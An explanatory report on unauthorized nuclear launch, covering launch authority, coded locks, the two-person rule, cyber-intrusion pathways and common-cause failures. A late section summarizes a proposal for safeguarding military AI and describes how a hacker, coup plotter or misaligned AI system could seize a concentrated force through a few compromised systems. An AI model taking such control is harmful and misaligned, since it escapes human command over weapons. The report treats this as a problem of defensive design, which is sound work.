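# Unauthorized Nuclear Use and the Effect of AI on Nuclear Command and Control

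## What counts as unauthorized nuclear use?

Unauthorized nuclear use is the use of a nuclear weapon without an order from anyone who has the authority to give one. Examples would include an officer firing a missile on his own initiative, a group stealing a warhead and setting it off, or an intruder sending a launch crew a false order that the crew carries out. Nine states have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea), and each wants its weapons to work whenever the right person gives the order and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named the conflict between these two demands the always/never dilemma. A state that cares most about "always" tends to accept looser controls. No unauthorized nuclear explosion has ever happened, but people have worried about one since nuclear weapons were first built,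 and cyberattack and military AI have raised new concerns.

### Authority and ability

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study by Mackenzie Knight-Boyle for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the American system works. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and send the data to command centers in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Officers there judge how credible the warning is and, if it looks serious enough, bring the president into an emergency conference. The president chooses a strike option and proves his identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon's command center then turns the choice into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, and launch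 crews compare its authentication codes with codes from a locked safe.

Launch authority is the right to start that process. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares the rules of all nine nuclear-armed states as of that year. In the United States, Russia and France the right belongs to an elected president, in Britain to the prime minister, and in North Korea to the supreme leader. India has a political council to authorize nuclear use, but its 2017 military doctrine leaves the final decision to the prime minister. In Pakistan a committee of civilians and military officers decides, and in China the Central Military Commission does. Israel appears to require the agreement of at least one official besides the prime minister.

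A person has sole authority if they can order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. The American president has this authority, which was originally meant to restrain nuclear use. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army's chief of staff wrote that no further bomb was to be dropped on Japan "without express authority from the President". In 1948, Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use the bomb, and the National Security Council made presidential control formal policy that September. Knight-Boyle points out that the usual argument for sole authority today is that one person can decide quickly, which is nearly the opposite of its original purpose.

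Authority to use nuclear weapons is a legal or political matter, while the ability to use them is physical and military. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, treat this as the key distinction in the subject. A president has the right to order a launch but cannot carry one out alone, while a launch crew operates the equipment but has no right to use it without an order. In Truman's day the bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could detonate it. Until 1997, crews of American missile submarines kept some technical capability to launch without contact with their superiors. Coded locks and the two-person rule, which requires two people for critical steps, exist largely to prevent people from being able to use nuclear weapons without authority. An authenticating code shows that whoever gave the order had the authority to give it, while an enabling code provides the ability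 to carry it out by unlocking the missile or warhead.

A leader can also authorize subordinates before a crisis to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, which is called pre-delegation. Eisenhower adopted it because early warning hardly existed and orders traveled slowly. In April 1956 he let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that allowed certain commanders to respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time or no way to reach the president. The last such American authority that Knight-Boyle could identify ended in 1992.

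Britain and Russia still had arrangements of this kind in 2019, according to Lewis and Tertrais. Each British prime minister writes letters for submarine commanders to open if an attack has destroyed the government. Russia has a last-resort system called Perimetr, through which officers on duty can send launch orders only if someone has activated it, nuclear weapons have exploded on Russian territory, and all contact with the leadership has been lost. A commander who fires under such instructions, when their conditions are met, is acting with authority. So whether a launch is unauthorized can depend on the wording of documents that outsiders have never seen.

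### UNIDIR's four pathways

Analysts have long sorted nuclear use into intentional and inadvertent. Wilfred Wan, in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a 2019 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), found this too coarse, since a deliberate launch in answer to a false alarm fits neither box well. Wan proposed four pathways instead:

- *Doctrinal use* follows a state's declared policy, ambiguities included. Retaliation for a nuclear attack is the plain example.
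- *Escalatory use* grows out of a crisis or a war already under way, as with a pre-emptive strike or use on the battlefield.
- *Unauthorized use* is use that the state has not sanctioned, including by rogue state actors, together with use by non-state actors of lost, stolen, diverted or crude devices.
- *Accidental use* comes from error, meaning technical malfunction and the human fallibility that goes with it.

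The definition of unauthorized use covers two different problems. A rogue officer works inside NC3 and has to get around its controls, whereas a group that builds a crude bomb never touches NC3, so even strict launch procedures would not slow it down. A stolen warhead lies in between, because its locks still matter. Wan notes that discussion in this century has centered on non-state actors. Al-Qaida spent nearly a decade trying to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, and in 2015 the Islamic State took about 40 kg of low-enriched uranium from scientific institutions in Iraq, though that is a long way from a weapon. The rogue officer is more relevant to command and control, and one can learn little about him from the terrorism literature.

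Wan states that unauthorized use has never occurred and recommends two measures against it. The first is to better protect weapons, materials and facilities against physical and digital intrusion, both in storage and in transit. The second is to better assess the risk through independent oversight inside each state, vulnerability assessments, and exchange of intelligence about incidents. Better assessment is needed because outsiders know so little. In 2019 the nine nuclear-armed states had nearly 14,000 nuclear weapons, and most of the procedures that protected them were secret. The record of no unauthorized explosions is reliable because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide, but it is much weaker evidence of how often somebody came close, since states have good reasons to keep quiet about their own breaches.

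### Where the categories blur

Wan warns that the four categories are not rigid, and the line between unauthorized and accidental use is the least clear. Most of the discussion of cyberattacks on nuclear systems comes under accidental use, on the ground that a detonation may no longer require physical access to a weapon. Yet someone who corrupts a command system to cause a launch is acting deliberately and without authority, which sounds like unauthorized use. Cyber defense of command systems is listed among the measures against unauthorized use. Coded locks, the two-person rule and proposed commitments to keep humans in nuclear decisions are listed under accidental use instead, though they include several of the main defenses against unauthorized use.

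Wan also concedes that accidental use "can be thought of as inherently unauthorized". That seems right, since nobody orders an accident. The remaining difference is intent. Use is unauthorized in the narrow sense if someone without authority means to cause the explosion, whether with a launch key or through a computer, and accidental if nobody means to cause it.

Other institutions define the terms differently. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025), SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, classifies escalation by what the state intended. Escalation is deliberate when the state wants it, inadvertent when the state did not foresee that its actions would lead to it, and accidental when it results from mistaken or unauthorized actions. A missile crew that fired without orders would therefore be an unauthorized case for Wan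 and an accidental one for SIPRI. Both usages are valid, but a claim about "accidental" nuclear risk is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

UNIDIR itself returned to the four types. Baklitskiy and Opatowski (2024), in *Nuclear Risks*, reported on a retreat in Montreux in 2023, where 14 non-governmental experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States used Wan's list to focus their talks, with the reminder that the types overlap. One participant observed that inadvertent escalation, driven by misperception or miscalculation in a crisis, has become the defining scenario for many efforts at risk reduction. The report gives four reasons for this attention:

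1. The scenario suits the outlook of the nuclear-weapon states, whose cooperation any progress requires.
2. Work on it can seem to restore deterrence and stability without giving up the ambiguity that those states value.
3. The collapse of arms control treaties, and worsening relations, bear on it most directly.
4. Familiar tools exist for it, such as hotlines, notifications and contacts between militaries.

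These reasons concern what governments are willing and equipped to discuss, not whether inadvertent escalation is the most likely route to nuclear use. Unauthorized use is hard for governments to discuss candidly because doing so would tell rivals where their own controls are weak. The British experts at the retreat said their main concern about unauthorized use was the breakdown since 2014 of cooperation among the five states on proliferation and nuclear forensics. That concern is more about other people's nuclear material than about any state's own chain of command.

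### Two historical cases

In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Navy used depth charges and hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface. The Americans did not know that the submarines had nuclear torpedoes, and the crews did not always recognize the explosions as signals. One captain told an officer to ready the submarine's nuclear torpedo for battle. Wan relates that, by some accounts, the captain could not reach the General Staff and decided against firing only after consulting his officers, including the brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard as second captain.

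Wan treats the episode mainly as a near case of escalatory use, but adds that historians dispute whether a launch required an order from Moscow. If an order was required, firing the torpedo would have been unauthorized, but if the captain had standing permission, the same act for the same reasons would have been an authorized act of war. The answer depends on what Moscow had told the captain before he sailed, and such rules can change during a crisis faster than the central authorities keep track of them.

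The Soviet coup of August 1991 is Wan's main example of the unauthorized pathway. Eight members of the government declared a state of emergency and seized control from Mikhail Gorbachev for about 72 hours. Gorbachev lost contact with the outside world, including the officers responsible for his nuclear briefcase, a device for sending launch orders. Loyal officers allegedly disabled it. The briefcases held by the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly stopped working after Gorbachev's went offline.

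Lewis and Tertrais describe the briefcases as a way to make sure an order got through, neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch. They also quote the analyst Bruce Blair, who said that in the Soviet system the president and the defense minister had the right to use nuclear weapons, while the chief of the General Staff and the relevant commanders together had the ability. If Blair is correct, the loss of the briefcases closed one channel for orders, but the generals kept the ability to use the weapons. Wan credits both human judgment and technical safeguards with the outcome. On Blair's account, judgment probably mattered more than the safeguards.

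The definition also depends on everyone knowing who holds authority, which was in dispute for three days during the coup in Moscow. An order from the plotters would have been unauthorized as long as Gorbachev remained the lawful president. If they had stayed in power, a similar order a year later would have counted as authorized.

### Four hypothetical cases

A nuclear launch on a forged order is unauthorized because the president never gave the order, even if everyone carrying it out believes he did. In this case the safeguard that matters is authentication, and it has failed because the forged message passed every check.

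**A pre-delegated commander who misjudges the conditions.** This case is hard to classify. From the 1960s the head of North American air defense could use low-yield weapons over US or Canadian territory under severe restrictions, and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. A commander who skipped those attempts would have had no authority, so the use would have been unauthorized. But suppose a commander may act only in a "major attack" and sincerely mistakes a smaller attack for a major one. If the president delegated that judgment to him, the use looks authorized but mistaken. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a subordinate who faced "a substantial Russian military action" and could not reach the president could start a thermonuclear war. Such a subordinate might well be following his instructions.

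**A leader who orders a launch on a false alarm.** In 1979 a simulated Soviet attack got into the live American warning system. The report reached the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who learned that it was false before he called the president. If the president had been told and had believed the report, he might have ordered a launch. Knight-Boyle cites estimates that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Wan lists use driven by a false alarm as accidental, which describes its cause, but the order itself would be valid, so the codes would match and the locks would open as designed. Protection therefore has to come before the order, through better warning or more time to question it.

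**A reckless launch order from a leader with sole authority is also authorized.** An American president has no legal duty to consult anyone, and could give the order even if every adviser objected. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that a president starting a nuclear war out of nowhere was "the most unlikely of the most unlikely scenarios". The order would still have to satisfy the law of armed conflict, and officers might refuse one that plainly did not. Lewis and Tertrais mention an American submarine captain who said he would insist on confirmation and a justification for a launch order in peacetime. They doubt that such resistance would hold in a crisis, when officers might obey even an irrational order. They suggest that Congress try to require the president to consult the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs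 if time permits, without giving any of them a veto. Safeguards against unauthorized use would not stop a reckless order from the president, because they check only where an order came from. Refusals by missile crews may not help much either. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, even if all six officers in the other three crews refuse.

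## How do states prevent unauthorized nuclear use?

The two-vote rule for American missile crews guards against both rogue crews and reluctant ones. It therefore supports both negative control, the assurance that nobody can use nuclear weapons without a valid order, and positive control, the assurance that forces can always use them when they receive one.

*Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) illustrates the always/never dilemma between these aims with two policies. If leaders let lower commanders use the weapons, the state can respond faster, but fewer people have to approve a launch. If leaders keep every step under political supervision, unwanted use is less likely, but an enemy has a better chance of destroying the weapons or killing the leaders before anyone responds. A few measures help with both aims. *The myth of the big red button* (Wiese), an article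 from an American missile base, describes the program that screens everyone with access to nuclear weapons, which is meant to remove people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered.

"Positive control" has a second meaning in the US military, almost the opposite of the first. The missile officers in Wiese's article use the phrase for assured launch and call the prevention of unauthorized launch "nuclear surety". But other military sources use it for the rule that forces may not proceed without an explicit order. General Horace Wade used it in roughly this second sense when he recalled his worries about his superior, Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's bomber and missile force. "Back in the days before we had real positive control," Wade said, SAC "had the power to do a lot of things". He was complaining that too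 little restrained Power, which is a problem of negative control. In this report, "positive control" always has the first meaning.

### Centralized and delegated control

Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) distinguishes two ways of managing a nuclear arsenal. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the ability to use the weapons, while under delegative control they leave it with military commanders. Arceneaux objects that this distinction covers only whether leaders delegate. Every state delegates at some point because soldiers have to deliver the weapons, so Arceneaux thinks the useful question is when leaders delegate.

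There are three arrangements for controlling nuclear weapons. Under delegative control, officers have complete weapons in peacetime, usually with few or no locks. Under conditional control, leaders keep the weapons under their own control in peacetime but hand them over to officers early in a crisis. Under assertive control, leaders wait until late in a crisis to hand them over, and often store warheads apart from missiles until then. Arceneaux considers assertive control the safest against unauthorized use, though a state that chooses it may be unable to retaliate after a first strike. Conditional control can look just as safe in peacetime, but its safeguards are removed when officers are frightened and information is poor.

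The American missile force does not fit any of the three neatly. Its crews work with complete, ready missiles every day but lack the codes to launch them. Codes and locks let a government disperse its weapons while keeping the ability to use them centralized.

### From the president to the launch crew

An American launch order must first pass authentication. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes how a duty officer at the Pentagon reads out a sequence of letters and the president answers with the matching response from a card. A match counts as proof that the order comes from the president or a lawful successor.

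Besides the authentication codes that launch crews check, the order contains an unlock code that they need to launch. For a limited strike, the president can release a selective code that works only for particular missiles and targets. But a president who expects to lose contact might release extra codes for backup strikes, or even a universal code that unlocks everything. The crews and their headquarters could then launch further strikes that the president had not ordered. Changing the codes afterwards often takes a day at a missile base, and submarines may need days or weeks to return to port for the change. Blair and colleagues conclude that the danger of unauthorized launch is greatest just after a first limited strike, when the president most needs to control escalation.

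Under the two-person rule, the two officers in a Minuteman launch center, an underground post that controls land-based missiles, have to turn their switches at the same moment. At Delta One, a Cold War launch center described in the National Park Service's *ewo countdown*, the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not reach both.

The two-person rule also requires the two officers to watch each other, and placing the switches far apart does not ensure that they do. Blair (2015) reports from his service as a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s that crew members regularly slept on duty and that the Air Force ignored it.

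When both officers turn their switches, the missile receives one vote. It needs a second, which can come from a different crew or an airborne command post. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, a crew can send its vote to any number of missiles in its squadron. Wiese adds that several crews together can override a crew that tries to block an authorized launch.

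### Five crews and two votes

Requiring a second vote makes an unauthorized launch less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five crews has a 0.001 chance of being compromised, meaning that it would send a vote without a valid order, and that the crews are independent. If one vote were enough to launch, the chance of at least one compromised crew would be 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.005. If a launch takes two votes, at least two crews have to be compromised. There are ten possible pairs, each with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, so the chance falls to about 0.00001.

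Now suppose the country has been attacked and each crew has a 0.5 chance of still being able to launch. A one-vote rule fails only if none of the five crews can launch, which has a probability of 1/32, so a valid order is carried out with probability 0.97. A two-vote rule also fails if exactly one crew can launch, which has a probability of 5/32, so the probability of success drops to 26/32, or 0.81.

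| Votes needed | Chance of enough compromised crews | Chance of carrying out a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.00000001 | 0.50 |

Requiring a second vote makes an unauthorized launch about 500 times less likely but raises the chance that a valid order fails from 3% to 19%. A third vote would remove little more risk and would leave the country with even odds of being able to respond. Under the two-vote rule, valid orders would fail less often than the table shows, because the airborne command post can replace lost crews. An unauthorized launch is also less likely than shown, because the crews would still need an unlock code.

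The calculation's biggest weakness is that it assumes the crews are compromised independently. If there is one chance in 10,000 that something such as a shared software flaw compromises all five crews at once, the risk under the two-vote rule is about 0.00011, eleven times the figure in the table. Requiring more votes would barely reduce that risk. The sleeping crews are a human example of failures that may not be independent. If Blair is right that the practice was widespread, a lapse in one launch center made a lapse in the next one more likely.

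How often American crews would carry out a valid order is also uncertain. According to the Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the military estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid message and take every step needed to commit a weapon. It does not combine this estimate with its figures for weapon reliability, so nobody knows the overall probability.

### Locks on the weapons

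A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded device in a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the correct code. PALs are part of use control, the US military's term for the design features, procedures and security that permit authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a US Defense Department manual, describes PALs as delaying a deliberate attempt to set off a weapon, not as making one impossible. Later PALs also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, and some warheads have sensors that detect tampering and disable critical parts.

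PALs mainly protect against someone who has the weapon but not the code, such as a thief, an allied pilot or a rogue guard. They offer no protection if an intruder has the code or if a false order includes it.

PALs do even less on missiles. Blair and colleagues report that technicians unlock the PALs on American missile warheads before fitting them, so missile crews never have to unlock a PAL to carry out a launch order. Other coded systems provide that protection instead. The Defense Department manual lists one that blocks the launch of land-based missiles and another that blocks the arming of bombs and cruise missiles. People often call all of these devices PALs, which has caused some confusion about what a PAL protects.

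The United States adopted the devices because it had little control over the nuclear weapons it stationed in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. In 1960 a congressional inspection team found German and Turkish aircraft on runways with foreign pilots in the cockpits and working American bombs on board. The only visible American control was one young sentry with a rifle. The sentry at the German base told the team that if the pilot tried to take off, he would shoot him, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist on the team, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

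Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending more weapons to the allies until there were plans for locks. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, officials feared both "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". In the White House memorandum *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, dated June 6, 1962, Kennedy decided to buy the locks for every weapon in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces and those meant for allies. The decision did not cover missiles based in the United States.

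The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had seen no need for changes. OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*, which reproduces an account of the documents, quotes an official named Pender, who was not surprised by this. He was disturbed by the impression that units in the field would use their weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the president. The military feared that locks would reduce its independence and that a faulty one might disable a weapon in wartime. It eventually accepted the locks, partly because locked weapons were safer to disperse and dispersal made them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture, so a device for negative control also improved positive control.

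The United States installed PALs slowly. In 1974, during an armed dispute between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs. Fitting the rest took about two more years. As late as 1981, roughly half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks.

### The all-zero code

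For land-based missiles, the dispute is over whether the lock provided any protection before 1977. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) recounts Blair's conversation with Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, who believed he had put effective locks on the Minuteman missiles. Blair told him that Strategic Air Command had set the code to eight zeros and that every crew knew it. The launch checklist had crews confirm that nobody had dialed in a digit other than zero. McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

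Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Air Force, when asked by the House Armed Services Committee, denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair's 2015 reply relied on the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 Minuteman manual shows the code switches set to 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. A step for inserting an unlock code first appears in the March 1978 manual. Blair also quotes SAC's official history for 1977, which describes "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centers to end their "independent launch capability".

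That last passage is the strongest evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on which digits the code contained. If SAC had to remove the code from the launch centers in 1977, crews had it at hand before then, so it did little to restrain them. The denial might be true in some narrow sense, for instance if it meant that no crew had ever enabled a missile for a wartime launch, but it does not answer Blair's main charge.

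Blair's two accounts differ on why SAC made the change. In 2004 he placed it directly after his own campaign to protect the missiles against terrorists. In 2015 he said SAC wanted to save money by using fewer crews, so each crew would be on alert more often. To compensate, SAC decided to let officers nap on duty, and it therefore needed a technical barrier to replace the second officer's watch. The SAC history supports the 2015 explanation.

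### Submarines and other countries

The US Navy relied on procedure instead of coded locks for much longer. It saw less reason for locks because a submarine at sea is hard to steal from and has no foreign crew. Messages also reach submarines slowly, so the Navy saw more danger that a missing code would prevent a valid launch. Firing took several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew. The 1996 Defense Department manual lists coded systems for bombs, cruise missiles and land-based missiles, but none for the ballistic missiles on submarines. The Navy added coded control soon afterwards. Today the crew needs an unlock code from outside the submarine, and two senior officers have to take the firing key from a safe.

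Britain never adopted PALs, the coded locks that other states use. Arceneaux reports that it declined the American technology and trusted the professionalism of its officers. There is little public evidence for judging how reliable this approach is, beyond the fact that no officer has yet betrayed that trust.

Elsewhere the evidence is thinner:

- **Russia** has PALs, but Arceneaux expects it to remove such controls early in a crisis as it prepares its forces.
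- **China** has historically kept warheads away from missiles, with a political commissar at the storage site who releases them only on orders from the top leadership. It probably has coded devices too.
- **Pakistan** turned down American PALs because it suspected that the United States would use them to disable its weapons. It built its own version, which its forces may bypass in a crisis.
- **North Korea** has no known locks of this kind. A party committee holds the warheads in peacetime.

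Arceneaux concludes from the British and Pakistani refusals that attempts to share the technology have largely failed. France is a partial exception. In the 1970s its scientists described their designs to American colleagues, who told them when they were on the wrong track. In the early 1990s China asked for help with PALs, but the Clinton administration refused because it feared that helping would reveal too much about American warheads.

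### Applying the safeguards to military AI

In October 2026 the research organization Forethought published a proposal to borrow from this experience for armed forces that rely on AI. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, sorts nuclear safeguards into three groups:

- *Integrity of command* means that forces act only on genuine orders. Authentication codes belong here.
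- *Containment* limits how much of the force any one compromised person or system can reach, and avoids a weakness common to all of it. A selective unlock code has this effect.
- *Soundness of command* is a check on the order itself, even when it really comes from the top. Either more than one party has to agree, or people lower down can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Torges argues that human armies have an easily overlooked safeguard in their soldiers, who mostly obey but can question a strange order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. Autonomous systems that obey perfectly would remove this safeguard. Some air forces are already developing drones that a single crewed aircraft directs, and AI could later coordinate the drones as well. If this process continued, a handful of people or systems would control a decisive share of the force. A hacker, a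 coup plotter or a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its operators did not intend) could then seize that share by gaining control of only a few people or systems.

Torges proposes building all three kinds of safeguard into military AI. That would mean authenticating commands (integrity), limiting what any one part of the network controls (containment), and either requiring several parties to commit the force or having systems lower down refuse certain orders (soundness). Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control against intruders, but expects resistance to soundness, because it restricts the commander, who usually has to agree to it.

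American nuclear practice mostly fits this prediction. Presidents have accepted elaborate checks on whether an order is theirs, while keeping sole authority over what to order. But the history of the locks suggests that integrity can meet resistance too. Kennedy wanted PALs because they strengthened his control over the weapons. The Joint Chiefs saw no need for change, and SAC, according to Blair, quietly made its own lock useless. The resistance came from officers who stood to lose discretion. An army of obedient machines would have fewer such officers, so its leaders could probably impose integrity of command more easily than Kennedy did, and they would also have fewer subordinates who could refuse a bad order.

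## Could a cyber intrusion cause an unauthorized launch?

A cyber intrusion could in principle cause an unauthorized launch, but it is hard to trace a complete path from a hacked computer to a missile leaving its silo. An intruder could more plausibly deceive a leader into giving a valid launch order. The resulting launch would be just as disastrous, but it would not be unauthorized.

### Always/never as a security policy

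*Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) restates always/never as a computer security policy, a rule about who may do what with a system. Authorized people must always be able to detect threats that call for a nuclear response and to launch that response, and unauthorized people must never be able to launch. Because the policy covers detection, an intruder can violate it by blinding a sensor, even without access to a weapon.

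Every security policy depends on a trusted computing base, the set of protection mechanisms that enforce it. The policy may fail if a component inside the base fails, but it should survive failures elsewhere. Avin and Amadae argue that the base for nuclear deterrence includes, at a minimum, every critical system for command, communications, intelligence and surveillance. They also worry about less central systems, such as the satellites that relay images, the simulators that planners use to test strategies, and the networks that carry news to officials.

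Most of the nuclear command and control system exists to ensure that weapons can be launched when ordered. A broken satellite link can stop a valid order from arriving, but it cannot produce a false order with the right codes. Preventing unauthorized launch depends on a much smaller set of codes, locks, launch equipment and the people in charge of them. That may be why Avin and Amadae concede that it is "not always easy" to chart a scenario that runs from a hacked peripheral system to an unauthorized launch. Both of the scenarios they work out in detail instead threaten a state's ability to launch when ordered. In one, a state hacks a rival's command systems to monitor or disrupt them. In the other, it uses targeted messages to deprive the rival's nuclear forces of money, recruits and resolve.

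### Forged orders, insiders and false warnings

An intruder might cause unauthorized use by forging a launch order or by altering a genuine one, for instance to turn a limited strike into a larger one. The main obstacles are the authentication and unlock codes. An intruder who managed to transmit on a military channel would still need to match codes that crews keep in a safe, off the network. The two-person rule and the second vote protect against disloyal crews, so they would not help much against a forgery good enough to deceive loyal ones.

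An intruder might instead help an insider, perhaps by obtaining a code he lacks or by hiding his actions from his superiors. This would also be unauthorized use, and here the two-person rule, the locks and personnel screening do matter. Avin and Amadae point out that no computer system is perfectly secure and that safeguards work by making attacks harder. Under the two-person rule, an attacker must compromise two insiders instead of one, and to reach an isolated network he must get physical access. However, a compromised machine might take the place of the second insider.

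False warning data could lead a president to retaliate for an attack that never happened. The order would be valid, so this is not unauthorized use, and the codes and locks offer no protection. The safeguards are independent sensors, ideally based on different physical principles, and people willing to doubt what the sensors report. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw signals of incoming American missiles and decided that they were a false alarm because he "couldn't trust the computers", according to Patricia Lewis and Beyza Unal's chapter in *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks*, a 2017 UNIDIR volume edited by Borrie, Caughley and Wan. Lewis and Unal add that the American false alarm of 1979 illustrates one form a cyberattack could take.

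Of these possibilities, a false warning would probably require the least from an intruder. He would have to produce false readings from several sensors and convince the officers who assess them. He would not need any codes, because the president, if deceived, would authorize the launch and the crews would carry it out.

### What UNIDIR and others have studied

Lewis and Unal list 13 kinds of vulnerable technology, from the links between command centers to weather data. They call it a myth that nuclear facilities and platforms have no connection to the internet. Submarines, for example, receive radio signals and weather updates, and malware could enter their systems during design or maintenance. Contractors with strict vetting may also pass work to smaller firms without it. Lewis and Unal still think existing defenses may be good enough to prevent serious harm, though intruders will probably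 steal some information. In their view, the most significant effect may be that leaders in a crisis no longer know which information to trust.

UNIDIR's later report, *The Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (Wan, Kastelic and Krabill, 2021), barely deals with unauthorized launch. It examines which intrusions might lead a nuclear-armed state to consider a nuclear response. One passage that comes close to the question here mentions internal American tests in the 1990s that found a back door into the system for broadcasting launch orders to Trident submarines. Wan and colleagues use the tests to argue that a state that discovered such an intrusion might doubt its ability to retaliate and might react forcefully. They do not report that the testers could have produced a valid order, so the tests are evidence only of access to the broadcast system.

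The other passage is about intrusions that cut crews off from their superiors, as a Soviet submarine crew reportedly was in 1962. If an isolated crew decided to fire, its standing orders would determine whether the launch was unauthorized.

UNIDIR's workshop later that year had the same emphasis. According to its summary report, also called *The Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (Kawamoto, Krabill and Spencer, 2022), participants discussed direct interference with command systems and weak points in supply chains, and warned governments against complacency. But they worried a great deal about misperception, since in a crisis, spying that causes no alarm in peacetime may look like preparation for battle. This priority is reasonable because the victim of an intrusion often can't tell spying from sabotage, but it also means UNIDIR's 2021 work gives little support to the claim that hackers could launch missiles.

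*Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (Bianco and Paul, 2024) warns that an attack on NC3 could sever the chain of command and lead to unauthorized or accidental use, and it lists false alarms as a separate danger. It is not obvious how severing the chain would lead to a launch, though. If crews need codes from above, cutting them off would normally prevent one.

In November 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, published a broader study, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025). It reports the range of views among 32 interviewed experts without seeking a consensus. The study's two "new pathways" to nuclear use, the growth of commercial space activity and the spread of non-nuclear weapons that can threaten nuclear forces, have little to do with unauthorized launch. Several interviewees also feared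 that an adversary could manipulate what a president sees and hears, for instance with forged audio or corrupted data, which might lead to "good decisions based on bad information". The danger is again that a president gives a valid order on a false basis.

### A flaw shared by every crew

A cyberattack could also undermine the calculation behind the two-vote rule by causing a common-cause failure, in which one fault or compromise defeats several safeguards that designers had assumed to be independent. Suppose again that each of five crews independently has a 0.001 chance of being compromised, and add a small chance that one shared flaw compromises all five at once. The table gives the chance that enough crews are compromised to launch.

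| Votes needed | No shared flaw | 0.0001 chance of a shared flaw | 0.00001 chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0051 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 0.00002 |
| 3 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

If the chance of a shared flaw is 0.0001, requiring a third vote lowers the risk of an unauthorized launch from 0.00011 to 0.0001, or by about 9%. It also cuts the chance of carrying out a valid order after an attack from 0.81 to 0.50. Keeping the two-vote rule and making the shared flaw ten times rarer lowers the risk by about 80% without reducing reliability. These numbers are invented, but whenever the shared risk is much larger than the risk from independent failures, a state gains more by making its crews' equipment less alike than by requiring more votes.

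Reza Lahidji explains in Borrie and colleagues' volume that nuclear power plants rely on successive lines of defense, on the assumption that no single event will disable several of them. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled them all. The official estimate of the probability of a severe accident with a large early release of radioactive material had been one in a million, but it was based on a 5.7-meter tsunami, and the actual one probably exceeded 10 meters. A study published ten years earlier had indicated that giant tsunamis struck the region about once every thousand years.

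Software can fail in the same way. Lewis and Unal describe a 2016 glitch that caused 15 GPS satellites to broadcast times that were off by 13 microseconds. Telecommunications companies, which all relied on the same signal, had thousands of errors over 12 hours.

Officers' failures may also be less independent than they seem. Shaw and colleagues argue that the screening of nuclear personnel rests on the assumption that an officer's weaknesses do not depend on what an adversary does. An adversary could now use AI and data from phones, social media and data brokers to identify many officers and put pressure on them at the same time. If such a campaign tripled each crew's chance of being compromised to 0.003, the risk under the two-vote rule would rise ninefold to about 0.00009, because two crews have to fail together. Persuading an officer to help start a nuclear war is presumably much harder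 than distracting or harassing him, so the campaign would probably do more to impede an authorized launch than to cause an unauthorized one.

### Isolation, old equipment and modernization

The usual reply to these fears is that nuclear command runs on isolated networks and old hardware, and that a launch requires physical steps, such as turning a key or opening a safe, that a hacker in another country cannot perform. This is a strong argument against a purely remote attack, and Avin and Amadae agree that awareness of the threat has greatly improved the security of core systems. The argument is weaker when the attacker works through suppliers or maintenance staff. Wan and colleagues mention that hackers who had compromised the software company SolarWinds breached Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helps produce American nuclear weapons. US officials reported no known impact.

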